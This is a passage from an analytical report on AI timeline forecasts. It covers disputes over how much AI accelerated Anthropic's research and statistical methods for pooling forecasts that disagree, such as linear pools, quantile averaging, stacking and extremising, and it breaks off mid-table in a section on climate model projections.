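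Filtering can change which parameter values look plausible, but it cannot add a cause that the equations leave out. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from a cause outside the model, filtering would still attribute it to AI's abilities, and the model would predict the SAR too early. The group considered changes to both parameters and equations to explain why the evidence had differed from its model's predictions, but reached no firm conclusion.

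Its members nevertheless agreed on the overall forecast. All of them now expected an SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used simpler reasoning. Training compute had not grown faster, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra allowed a range of two to three times. If labour and research compute are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, which could raise the necessary increase in labour to about tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year, though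 Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the hidden evidence.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute stayed on its previous trend. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic probably did expand its experiment compute. Additional compute is more valuable when researchers can write and run more experiments, so a company that saw a large uplift from AI would want to buy more.

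Greenblatt's formula shows how much this matters. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs:

overall progress = ⅔ × rate of software progress + ⅓

Doubling overall progress therefore requires software to improve 2.5 times as fast. If research compute stays on trend, labour has to rise by a factor of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3. If research compute doubles relative to its trend, that alone speeds up software by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. The remaining factor is 2.5 ÷ 1.37 = 1.83, which requires labour to triple. AI's share of the software speed-up is then ln 1.83 ÷ ln 2.5, or 66%, measured in logarithms so that the two contributions add up.

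| Research compute relative to trend | Labour uplift needed | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.3× | 100% |
| 1.5× | 3.8× | 80% |
| 2× | 3.0× | 66% |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 55% |
| 3× | 2.2× | 46% |
| 4× | 1.7× | 32% |

If these were the only two causes, METR's 80% would correspond to research compute about 50% above trend. Anthropic has not published the real figure, so people who accept both the doubled pace and the formula can still disagree about AI's share.

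Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimated the missing number from what a sensible company would do. In Greenblatt's formula, the value of an extra unit of research compute is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. A company keeps buying compute until this value falls to the price. If the price is constant, the ratio of labour to compute must stay constant too, so a 2.5-fold labour uplift leads to 2.5 times as much research compute. AI then accounts for 55% of the combined effect of labour and compute. Applying this share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, which is how Tadepalli arrives at less than half.

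The price may not be constant, since extra chips can be scarce or have to be diverted from serving customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Tadepalli acknowledges this. By his calculation, AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. With costs rising that steeply, the formula gives a share of 81%, because research compute grows only as labour^0.29.

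The split also depends on how the analyst assigns credit. In the row with a threefold labour uplift and twice the research compute, the labour uplift alone would raise overall progress to 1.55 times the old rate, so AI explains 55% of the acceleration if it is counted first. The extra compute alone would raise progress to 1.24 times the old rate, so adding AI second explains the remaining 76%. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the same dependence on order when they divided up variance. And if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither, and AI caused the whole acceleration. Tadepalli's smaller share measures how much progress would slow if someone restricted research compute, which matters for regulation.

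### How much faster researchers work

Forecasters also disagree about the labour uplift itself. METR reported informal polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to say how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported speedup reached twelvefold in October 2026, close to the tenfold uplift Cotra had calculated. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli thinks even a sevenfold uplift is implausible, because by Greenblatt's formula it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its research compute than give up its best AI. Anthropic would also rather lose 98% of its researchers, if doubling their number multiplies useful labour by only the square root of two. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trades, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli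 calculates that this corresponds to an uplift of only about 1.3. However, those researchers compared new AI with older AI rather than with none, and they worked at a different company, so the uplift at Anthropic could be considerably higher.

Other surveys fall in between. METR (2026) reported in May that respondents estimated a median speed-up of 3 times from using AI, but an increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times. This gap may arise because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to several published figures, assuming that research compute stays on trend.

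| Evidence | Labour uplift | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers' trades | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4× to 2× | 1.1× to 1.3× |
| Kwa's central estimate from code output | 2.5× | 1.4× |
| Survey in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview | 4× | 1.8× |
| Anthropic staff polls | 12× | 2.9× |

These figures measure different things for different groups of people, so treating them all as serial labour uplift is a simplification, but it lets us compare the effect of changing the uplift figure with that of changing the equation. With a fourfold uplift, moving σ from 0.5 to 2 changes overall progress from 1.5 to 1.9. Changing the uplift figure moves it from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of uplift figure therefore matters more than the choice of equation for explaining what happened in 2026.

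The required uplift also depends on the exponents. Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute taking the remainder. Doubling overall progress would then require an uplift of 3.7 or 21, respectively, instead of 5.3. He believes the AI Futures Model would require about eight. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview put the requirement at roughly ten times the observed uplift, which would be about fortyfold if its survey measured serial labour. Greenblatt doubts that it did and suspects that the survey figure had no precise meaning.

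### Whether the acceleration will continue

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that forecasters might draw. AI may be closer to automating its own research, and progress may also keep accelerating once it has done so. He considers METR's findings strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. To explain why, he divides the feedback into three steps:

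1. More capable AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, unless a shortage of compute prevents it.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

In the growth equation for software, the first two steps determine m and the third determines β. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to, because about two years' worth of ordinary capability gains seem to have produced a large amount of extra labour. He made smaller changes to the other two. Progress did get faster, so someone who doubts that AI supplied the labour should raise the estimate for the third step instead, unless hiring or research compute also grew unusually fast, which is Tadepalli's explanation.

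On the second step, METR's result is evidence against the most severe compute bottlenecks. With σ at 0.5 in the table above, no amount of labour can make software improve more than 2.2 times as fast, but doubling the pace of overall progress requires software to improve 2.5 times as fast. Either σ is higher than 0.5 or research compute rose above its trend. Davidson thinks compute may cap the speed-up at several times the present pace, and no company has yet gone fast enough to test that. He is less confident than the AI Futures Project that acceleration will continue, and thinks either outcome is still possible.

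The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress on the public version of the capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain this. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Perhaps large-scale training for reasoning doubled the pace at both companies but reached Anthropic later. In that case, Anthropic might continue at its new speed without accelerating further. This explanation is compatible with METR's suggestion that other factors mattered more in late 2025, but it does not fit well with METR's estimate for the present.

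Tadepalli also questions whether an AI that surpasses people at AI research would soon surpass them at everything else, since it might need data from other fields that is slow to collect. The AI Futures Model represents broader abilities as further milestones on the same path, and METR's study provides no evidence about this step. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public benchmarks, although its results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. That suggests AI assistance may not yet determine which company leads, unless the other companies are keeping much stronger models unreleased.

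The disagreements after METR's study are therefore of several kinds:

| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| How fast has Anthropic's research compute grown? | Input, undisclosed |
| How much faster do its researchers work? | Input, poorly measured |
| How much weight should labour have in the formula? | Parameter |
| Does AI's share include the compute it made worth buying? | Definition |
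| Does research compute respond to AI's usefulness or follow its own trend? | Structure |
| Was the late-2025 change due to AI assistance or to reasoning training? | Structure |
| Can much more labour make up for scarce compute? | Structure |
| Does skill at AI research lead quickly to skill at everything else? | Structure |

The inputs mostly concern what has already happened at Anthropic. What happens next depends more on the answers to the structural questions, particularly after an SAR arrives.

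### When the methods agree and the people do not

Three months before the study, the AI Futures Project had found almost the opposite pattern. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* set the level of AI needed for an AC in three ways: from METR's time horizons, from the uplift AI gives coders and from the leading company's revenue. With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three gave similar dates.

The group prefers coding uplift and offers a simple version of that method. It assumes that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI is no help at all, grows exponentially:

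time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the AC, with a doubling time of five months. Reaching the AC would then take log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which gives May 2028. In the full model, this growth speeds up as AI automates more of the work.

Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging because he had chosen the parameters without calculating their results. But the three methods only set the threshold. The rest of the model, including its projections of compute and its treatment of research automation, is the same for all three, so an error there would shift all three dates. Each method also requires a judgement about what level of hours, uplift or dollars corresponds to fully automated coding. The group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, and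 Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

The people using the model disagreed more than the methods did. Their final AC forecasts were:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

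Everyone used the same equations, but their medians are 26 months apart. The early ends of their ranges differ by five months, and the late ends by four decades.

Most of this comes from parameters and judgement. In the simple formula, replacing Kokotajlo's value of 2 for present uplift with the 4 from Anthropic's survey moves the predicted date of the AC from May 2028 to September 2027. Using 1.04, which he regards as roughly a lower bound, moves it to spring 2030. Lifland again added time for causes missing from the model. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%.

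In November the same three people accepted METR's result and all moved their SAR forecasts to 2027. A large enough surprise can make forecasts converge when the forecasters share a model and trust the measurement. Tadepalli used a similar equation but did not accept that AI had caused most of the acceleration, and kept a much later forecast.

### Forecasters given identical results

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute gave the same evidence to eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, and asked them for the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They defined tripling as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

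The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants had to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. This one assumption removed most of the gap, almost entirely by raising the superforecasters' median. Both groups would have learned little from better scores on day-long tasks, since many participants already expected them by 2027.

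The evidence did not resolve the participants' disagreement about what would follow. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. Most experts took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the economy. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

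Shared evidence narrowed the disagreement about the speed of AI progress but not about its consequences. METR calls the results suggestive because there were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The results also show how people expect to react to evidence, which may differ from how they would actually react.

### What a clean test would need

Each of these comparisons varies something besides structure. To isolate structure, all the modelers would need to forecast the same milestone from the same measurements. For the November dispute, those measurements would have to include the growth of research compute and a single, carefully defined measure of labour uplift. Each team would also need to refit its model to the same history, because the AI Futures Project's switch to an exponential trend showed how much an old parameter can distort the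 comparison.

The organisers would also need to run every model with every plausible value of the disputed inputs. A single shared value can hide a disagreement, as it does when research compute stays on trend, or make one look larger than it usually is. Teams should record their parameters and any personal adjustments before they see other teams' results. Otherwise they may adjust their results towards each other's, as Gillingham and colleagues suspected the climate-economy modellers had done.

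Even then, some models could not use all the evidence. Davidson's semi-informative priors have no term for the speed of research, so METR's estimate would not change their forecast. The organisers would have to count this as a structural difference.

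## How to combine models that disagree

Nobody has run such a test, so anyone who needs a single forecast has to combine the models without knowing why they disagree. The combined forecast depends heavily on the rule they use. In the opening section, Model A has a mean of 2029 and a standard deviation of 2 years, and Model B has a mean of 2039 and a standard deviation of 4 years. If both distributions are normal and get equal weight, three common pooling rules give combined standard deviations of 5.9, 3 and 2.5 years.

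### Three ways to average two distributions

The *linear pool* averages probabilities. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability under model i that the milestone arrives by date x, and wᵢ is the model's weight, then:

F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)

Model A gives a 69% chance of arrival by 2030 and model B gives 1%, so the equally weighted pool gives 35%. The pool's mean is 2034. Its variance is 35, as calculated in the opening section, and 25 of that comes from the distance between the models' means.

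The *quantile average* averages dates instead. It takes the date at which each model reaches a given probability p, written Fᵢ⁻¹(p), and averages those dates:

F⁻¹(p) = Σ wᵢFᵢ⁻¹(p)

Model A reaches 10% in mid-2026 and model B in late 2033, so the quantile average reaches it in early 2030. With normal distributions, this is the same as averaging the means and the standard deviations, which gives a mean of 2034 and a standard deviation of 3 years.

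The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the models' densities fᵢ(x), which measure how probable each date is relative to the others. Each density is first raised to the power of its model's weight, and a constant c rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

f(x) = c × Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ

With normal distributions, this averages the models' precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The precisions of A and B are 1/4 and 1/16, which average to 0.156, so the pooled variance is 6.4. Model A is four times as precise as B, so the pooled mean lies four-fifths of the way from B to A, at 2031.

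| | Mean | Standard deviation (years) | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2029 | 2 | 69% | Almost 0 |
| Model B | 2039 | 4 | 1% | 40% |
| Linear pool | 2034 | 5.9 | 35% | 20% |
| Quantile average | 2034 | 3 | 9% | 2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2031 | 2.5 | 35% | 0.02% |

Only the linear pool keeps the variance between the models. If model B's mean moved from 2039 to 2060, the linear pool's standard deviation would rise to 15.8 years, while the other two would stay at 3 and 2.5. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) proves that the variance of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are and never exceeds the forecasts' average variance. Here the quantile average has a variance of 9, and the forecasts' average variance is 10.

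The logarithmic pool favours dates to which both models give a reasonably high probability. Model B gives a 40% chance of arrival after 2040, but model A gives it almost no chance, so the pool does too. If one model gives a date a probability of exactly zero, the pooled probability is also zero, whatever the other models give.

### When to keep the disagreement

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing between the first two rules by asking why the forecasts differ. The linear pool is appropriate if the models describe alternative futures, any of which could happen. It therefore suits Whitfill and colleagues' two forecasts, in which the time horizon follows either time or computation. The quantile average is appropriate if each model is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, because the high and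 low errors then partly cancel. It suits forecasts from two analysts who fit the same exponential to slightly different versions of METR's record.

Howerton and colleagues tested this advice on a simulated epidemic in a town of 1,000 people. Four models assumed different transmission rates. Two also assumed that immunity wears off, so people can catch the disease again, and the other two assumed that it lasts. The researchers then generated outcomes under ten combinations of transmission rate and immunity and scored the pooled forecasts against those outcomes.

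In the structure without reinfection, total cases over a year cannot exceed 1,000, but in the structure with reinfection they often reach 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept a peak in that upper range. The quantile average moved the peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that neither structure makes likely. The linear pool scored better in 84% of the simulated outcomes.

How long immunity lasts hardly affected the number of cases in the worst week, because the first wave peaks before anyone loses protection. The models therefore differed mainly in one parameter for this question, and the quantile average scored better in 54% of outcomes. That figure rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates. The best rule for combining the same models can therefore change with the question. However, the researchers drew every true outcome from within the range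 the models covered, and nobody can guarantee that AI outcomes will fall within the range of AI risk models.

A mixed set of models may need both rules, with quantile averaging to remove small differences between variants and a linear pool to keep the large differences between structures. Suppose model A has a close variant with a mean of 2031 and the same standard deviation of 2 years. Averaging their quantiles gives a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 2 years. A linear pool of that result with model B then has a mean of 2034.5 and a standard deviation of 5.5 years.

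Tests on real forecasts have given mixed results about which rule works better. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared the two rules on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. The quantile average did better, both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

Cooke, however, found that the equally weighted linear pool was better calibrated than the quantile average across 49 studies that asked experts about uncertain quantities in their own fields. The experts had also answered questions with known answers, so he could test whether the true answers fell within the pooled ranges as often as they should. At the 5% significance level, the quantile average failed this test in 28 studies and the linear pool failed it in two.

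The individual forecasters' calibration may explain much of this conflict. Howerton and colleagues point out that a linear pool of differing, well-calibrated forecasts is too wide. But when each forecast is too narrow, the extra width helps correct the overconfidence. Only 26% of the 530 experts in Cooke's studies passed his test on their own. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for epidemics. Linear pools tend to be too wide for forecasts a few weeks ahead, but a version of the linear pool did best on longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where the individual models were more overconfident. AI timeline models forecast years ahead and differ in structure, so the linear pool is the better default for them.

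The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, which Cooke mentions. It is *externally Bayesian*, meaning that updating each forecast on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Suppose one model gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2035 and another gives 20%, so the logarithmic pool gives 38%. If evidence arrives that is four times as likely when the milestone is coming by 2035 as when it is not, the result is 71% in either order.

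With the weights fixed at one half, the linear pool gives 73% if we pool the models before updating on the evidence and 68% if we update each model first. The evidence was more likely under the first model, so that model's weight should rise to 64%, and both orders then give 73%. The linear pool therefore handles new evidence consistently as long as the forecaster also updates the weights.

### Weights from the data

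Bayesian model averaging, which the opening section introduced, is a linear pool that gives model Mₖ this weight:

wₖ = p(data | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) ÷ Σ p(data | Mⱼ) × p(Mⱼ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the model's probability before the data, and p(data | Mₖ) is the probability the model gave to the observed data. Even when every listed model is wrong, the weights concentrate on the one closest to the truth as data accumulate.

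*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* illustrates the problem with data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models have the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8. All are wrong, but the closest two are the model with mean 3, which is off by 0.4, and the model with mean 4, which is off by 0.6. Despite this small difference, each observation typically multiplies the odds in favour of the closer model by about 1.1, and after 100 observations the median odds are 22,000 to 1. The formula compares only the listed models, so the growing weight does not show that the leading model is good.

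The weights also depend on how modelers describe their uncertainty about parameters. If a parameter's prior range is already much wider than the range of values that fit the data, making it ten times wider hardly changes the model's predictions but cuts the model's weight roughly tenfold. Two models with the same equations and almost the same forecasts could therefore receive very different weights.

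*Stacking* chooses the weights that make the combined forecast predict best. The analyst leaves out one observation yᵢ, fits each model to the rest, and checks how much probability the pool gives to the missing value. Repeating this for all n observations gives an average score, and the weights maximise it:

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ log[Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ | other data, Mₖ)]

In the example, stacking gives about 60% of the weight to the model with mean 3 and about 40% to the model with mean 4. More data do not push either weight to zero. The mixture is still not the true distribution, but it predicts better than either model alone.

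Stacking weights models by scoring their predictions against outcomes, and the arrival of transformative AI will supply at most one outcome. METR's time horizons supply more, but weights based on them would favor models that predict the next few horizons well, which may not be the models that best predict transformative AI. The scores could hardly distinguish between Whitfill and colleagues' two structures, which fit past horizons about equally well. METR's record is also short. In the stacking paper's regression simulations, leave-one-out scores were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. The curves that titotal fitted to METR's record had three parameters and 11 data points, or fewer than four per parameter.

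A forecaster could instead weight models or people by their accuracy on other questions. In 40 of Cooke's 49 studies, weighting experts by their answers to questions with known answers gave the best combined score, although this comparison used the same questions to set and test the weights. For AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of accuracy with long-term views suggests that such weights would favour neither high nor low estimates.

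### Equal weights, duplicates and outliers

Without good evidence for unequal weights, equal weights are a reasonable start. Howerton and colleagues describe them as surprisingly robust in many fields. But equal weights give more influence to whichever group publishes the most models. In the opening section, adding a copy of model A moved the combined mean from 2034 to 2032, although the copy contained no new information.

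A *dilution prior* corrects this by dividing one share among similar models. Model A and its copy get 25% each and model B gets 50%, which restores the mean of 2034 and the standard deviation of 5.9 years. Bayesian model averaging needs this correction, but stacking does not, because in theory copies add nothing to the set of possible mixtures. In the stacking paper's experiment, adding more copies of the model with mean 4 raised its total weight under Bayesian model averaging and made the forecasts worse.

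With AI models, the forecaster has to decide which ones count as near-duplicates. The AI Futures Model and the AI 2027 timelines model, for instance, share authors and data but not all their equations. A sensible approach is to give each family of structures one share of the weight and divide it among the family's members. Bio Anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model might get one share between them, and Davidson's semi-informative priors another. Some people would group the models differently, so the forecaster should also report how much the result changes under another grouping.

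*Trimming* gives some forecasts no weight. *Exterior trimming* removes the highest and lowest probabilities at each date and averages the rest, which usually narrows the pool. The median is the most extreme form of exterior trimming. *Interior trimming* removes the middle probabilities and widens the pool, which helps when forecasts are overconfident and close together.

When Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate, exterior trimming improved the linear pool's forecast of peak cases in 69% of outcomes. But they had deliberately placed that model outside the range from which they drew the truth. In a real ensemble, the outlier may be the only model that includes an important cause. Model D from the opening section, with a mean of 2060, could be such an outlier. An equal pool of A, B and D has a standard deviation of 13.4 years, but trimming the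 highest and lowest probabilities at each date leaves practically nothing but model B, with a standard deviation of 4 years. Trimming is useful against coding mistakes and careless answers, but using it on structural disagreement removes the differences the ensemble was meant to show.

### Extremising

The pooling rules described so far give an answer between the forecasts. That can be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence for the same conclusion. *Extremising* moves a pooled probability further towards 0 or 1.

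Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, use a rule with one adjustable number, a. It works with *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For n forecasts with odds o₁ to oₙ:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(a/n)

If a is 1, this is the *geometric mean of odds*, which is also what the logarithmic pool gives for a yes-or-no question. A larger a moves the result further from 50%. Two forecasts of 70% have odds of 2.33 each, so they pool to 70% if a is 1 and to 84% if a is 2. The rule did better than several widely used alternatives on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

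The right value of a depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) gives an example. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it is 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine the right answer.

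In the formula, a should be 1 if the two forecasters saw the same flip and 2 if they saw different ones. When the prior probability is 50% and the forecasters' evidence is normally distributed and equally correlated, a should equal the effective number of independent forecasts. Ten forecasters who each give odds of 2 to 1 would justify odds of 1,024 to 1 if their evidence were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, they are equivalent to only about 1.6 independent forecasters, and the pooled odds are about 3 to 1, or 75%.

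AI forecasters rely on many of the same measurements and read each other's work, so there is little reason to extremise their average much. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) finds that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremising, while those from widely different sources need a lot. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than his model's because its three ways of setting the threshold for an Automated Coder (AC) agreed. Those three methods are far from independent, so their agreement justified only a small adjustment.

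Extremising also requires a starting probability. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, describes two experts who collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If both started at 50%, each found evidence against the claim, and combining their evidence gives 10%. If both started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and combining their evidence gives 50%. The formula above assumes a starting point of 50%. Forecasters disagree on a starting probability for an AI catastrophe, so raising pooled odds to a higher power could move the estimate in the wrong direction.

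### Pooling probabilities of catastrophe

Estimates of catastrophic risk often differ by orders of magnitude, so the type of average matters a lot. Suppose four models put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The table also shows what happens when one estimate changes.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
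| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 90% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, so it hardly changes when the lowest one falls a thousandfold. The same fall cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than four-fifths. The median uses only the two middle estimates, so raising the highest estimate or lowering the lowest doesn't change it.

If one of the four models is right and each is equally likely to be, the probability of catastrophe is the mean of their estimates, 15.3%. This is the linear pool for a yes-or-no question and the figure to use when calculating expected harm. If the 0.1% model turns out to be right, the government will have spent too much on prevention, but that does not make the possibility of a 50% risk less serious.

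The geometric mean of odds can also give inconsistent answers. In an example from the essay on averaging probabilities, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is about 97%. The three figures can be rescaled to add up to 100%, but then the probability of an outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

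Some readers of the essay defended the geometric mean. One pointed out that if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets well worth buying. Another simulated forecasters who all follow the same stream of news but stop reading at different times. Averaging the logarithms of the odds worked better there because it gives extreme forecasts more influence, which helps when they reflect more knowledge, and in the simulation they tended to come from the people who had read the most.

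It is hard to tell whether that is true of very low estimates of AI risk. The twelve individual reviews of Carlsmith's report show how much the answer matters. If we count "below 0.001%" as 0.001% and "above 77%" as 77%, the mean is 17%, the median is about 3% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.3%. Without the two lowest estimates, the mean rises only to 20%, while the geometric mean of odds rises to 7%. Anyone who reports the 1.3% is therefore relying heavily on two reviewers having known something the other ten did not.

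The mean has the opposite weakness, since one careless answer of 100% among twelve would add several percentage points. The median resists both kinds of error, but it would stay the same if every estimate above the middle rose to 99%. For decisions about rare and very large harms, the mean is the best single figure, provided the high estimates come from credible people or models. Publishing all the estimates alongside the mean lets readers see how many of them account for most of the total.

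### Pooling the August 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project's three forecasters published the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their AC dates in August 2026. A linear pool needs the probability at every date, so we have to fill in the rest of each distribution. Shandross and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to draw a smooth curve through the published percentiles and assume a standard shape for the tails.

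The calculation here assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time from mid-August 2026 follows a normal curve, with a different width on each side of the median. If m is the median waiting time and q is the wait until the 90th percentile, the probability of arrival within a later time t is:

F(t) = Φ(1.28 × ln(t/m) ÷ ln(q/m))

Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution, which reaches 90% at 1.28. For dates before the median, ln(m/p) replaces ln(q/m), where p is the wait until the 10th percentile. For Kokotajlo, p is 5 months, m is 15 and q is 44.

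The curve passes through all nine published percentiles, and two other figures provide a rough check. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, while the curve gives 58% and 76%.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
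| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | February 2027 | September 2028 | January 2047 |
| Quantile average of dates | March 2027 | December 2028 | May 2050 |
| Quantile average of log waiting times | February 2027 | October 2028 | March 2042 |

The way the percentiles are connected affects the late end of the linear pool much more than its median. Using straight lines in calendar time would move the median by three months, to December 2028, but would push the 90th percentile beyond 2050. By January 2047, Kokotajlo's curve is at almost 100%, Halstead's at 89% and Lifland's at 81%, so the pool's last few percentage points depend mostly on how Halstead's and Lifland's tails are drawn.

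Long tails like these also make the quantile average sensitive to the choice of scale. Its 90th percentile is 2050 if we average dates and 2042 if we average the logarithms of waiting times, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of Lifland's 2070. The forecasts don't determine which scale is correct. The linear pool gives the same answer on either scale once the three curves are fixed.

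All three forecasters use the same equations, so the pool also needs a share for "none of these models" in case the shared structure is wrong. A share of 20% is a judgement, as was the chance of a flawed argument in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula.

We can bound the effect of that 20% share without deciding what happens if the model is wrong. If the pool gives a probability F of an AC by some date, the total probability must lie between 0.8F, where none of the 20% has led to an AC by then, and 0.8F + 0.2, where all of it has. The final column of the next table fills in the 20% with Ord's broad distribution, which has a median of 2038. That distribution is probably somewhat late for an AC, because Ord was forecasting a more advanced milestone.

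| AC by the end of | Linear pool | 20% left open | 20% on Ord's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 36% | 29% to 49% | 30% |
| 2030 | 70% | 56% to 76% | 60% |
| 2040 | 87% | 69% to 89% | 80% |

With the 20% left open, the median can fall anywhere from January 2028 to September 2029. The 90th percentile can be as early as the start of 2042, but if the 20% means an AC never arrives, there is no 90th percentile. With Ord's distribution, the median is June 2029, nine months later than without the extra share, and the 90th percentile moves from 2047 to 2062.

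All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, a condition the three forecasters adopted in August. The share for "none of these models" does not cover a deliberate slowdown, so a forecast of when an AC will actually arrive would need to allow for one separately.

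## How forecasts under structural uncertainty have fared in other fields

The 20% share for "none of these models" was a guess, because there are too few outcomes to estimate how often models of AI risk fail. Other fields have many more outcomes, so their forecasts can be checked for whether the outcome fell within their range and whether a combined forecast did better than the individual models.

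### Climate: wrong emissions or wrong physics

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming that followed. It separates errors in the inputs, where the modelers expected the wrong emissions, from errors in the model, where it responds wrongly to the right emissions.

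Inputs to a climate model can be expressed as *forcing*, the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. The first test compared projected and observed warming over time. The second compared the warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, so the result is in degrees. A projection passed a test if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

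| | Warming over time matched | Warming over time did not match |
|---|---|---|
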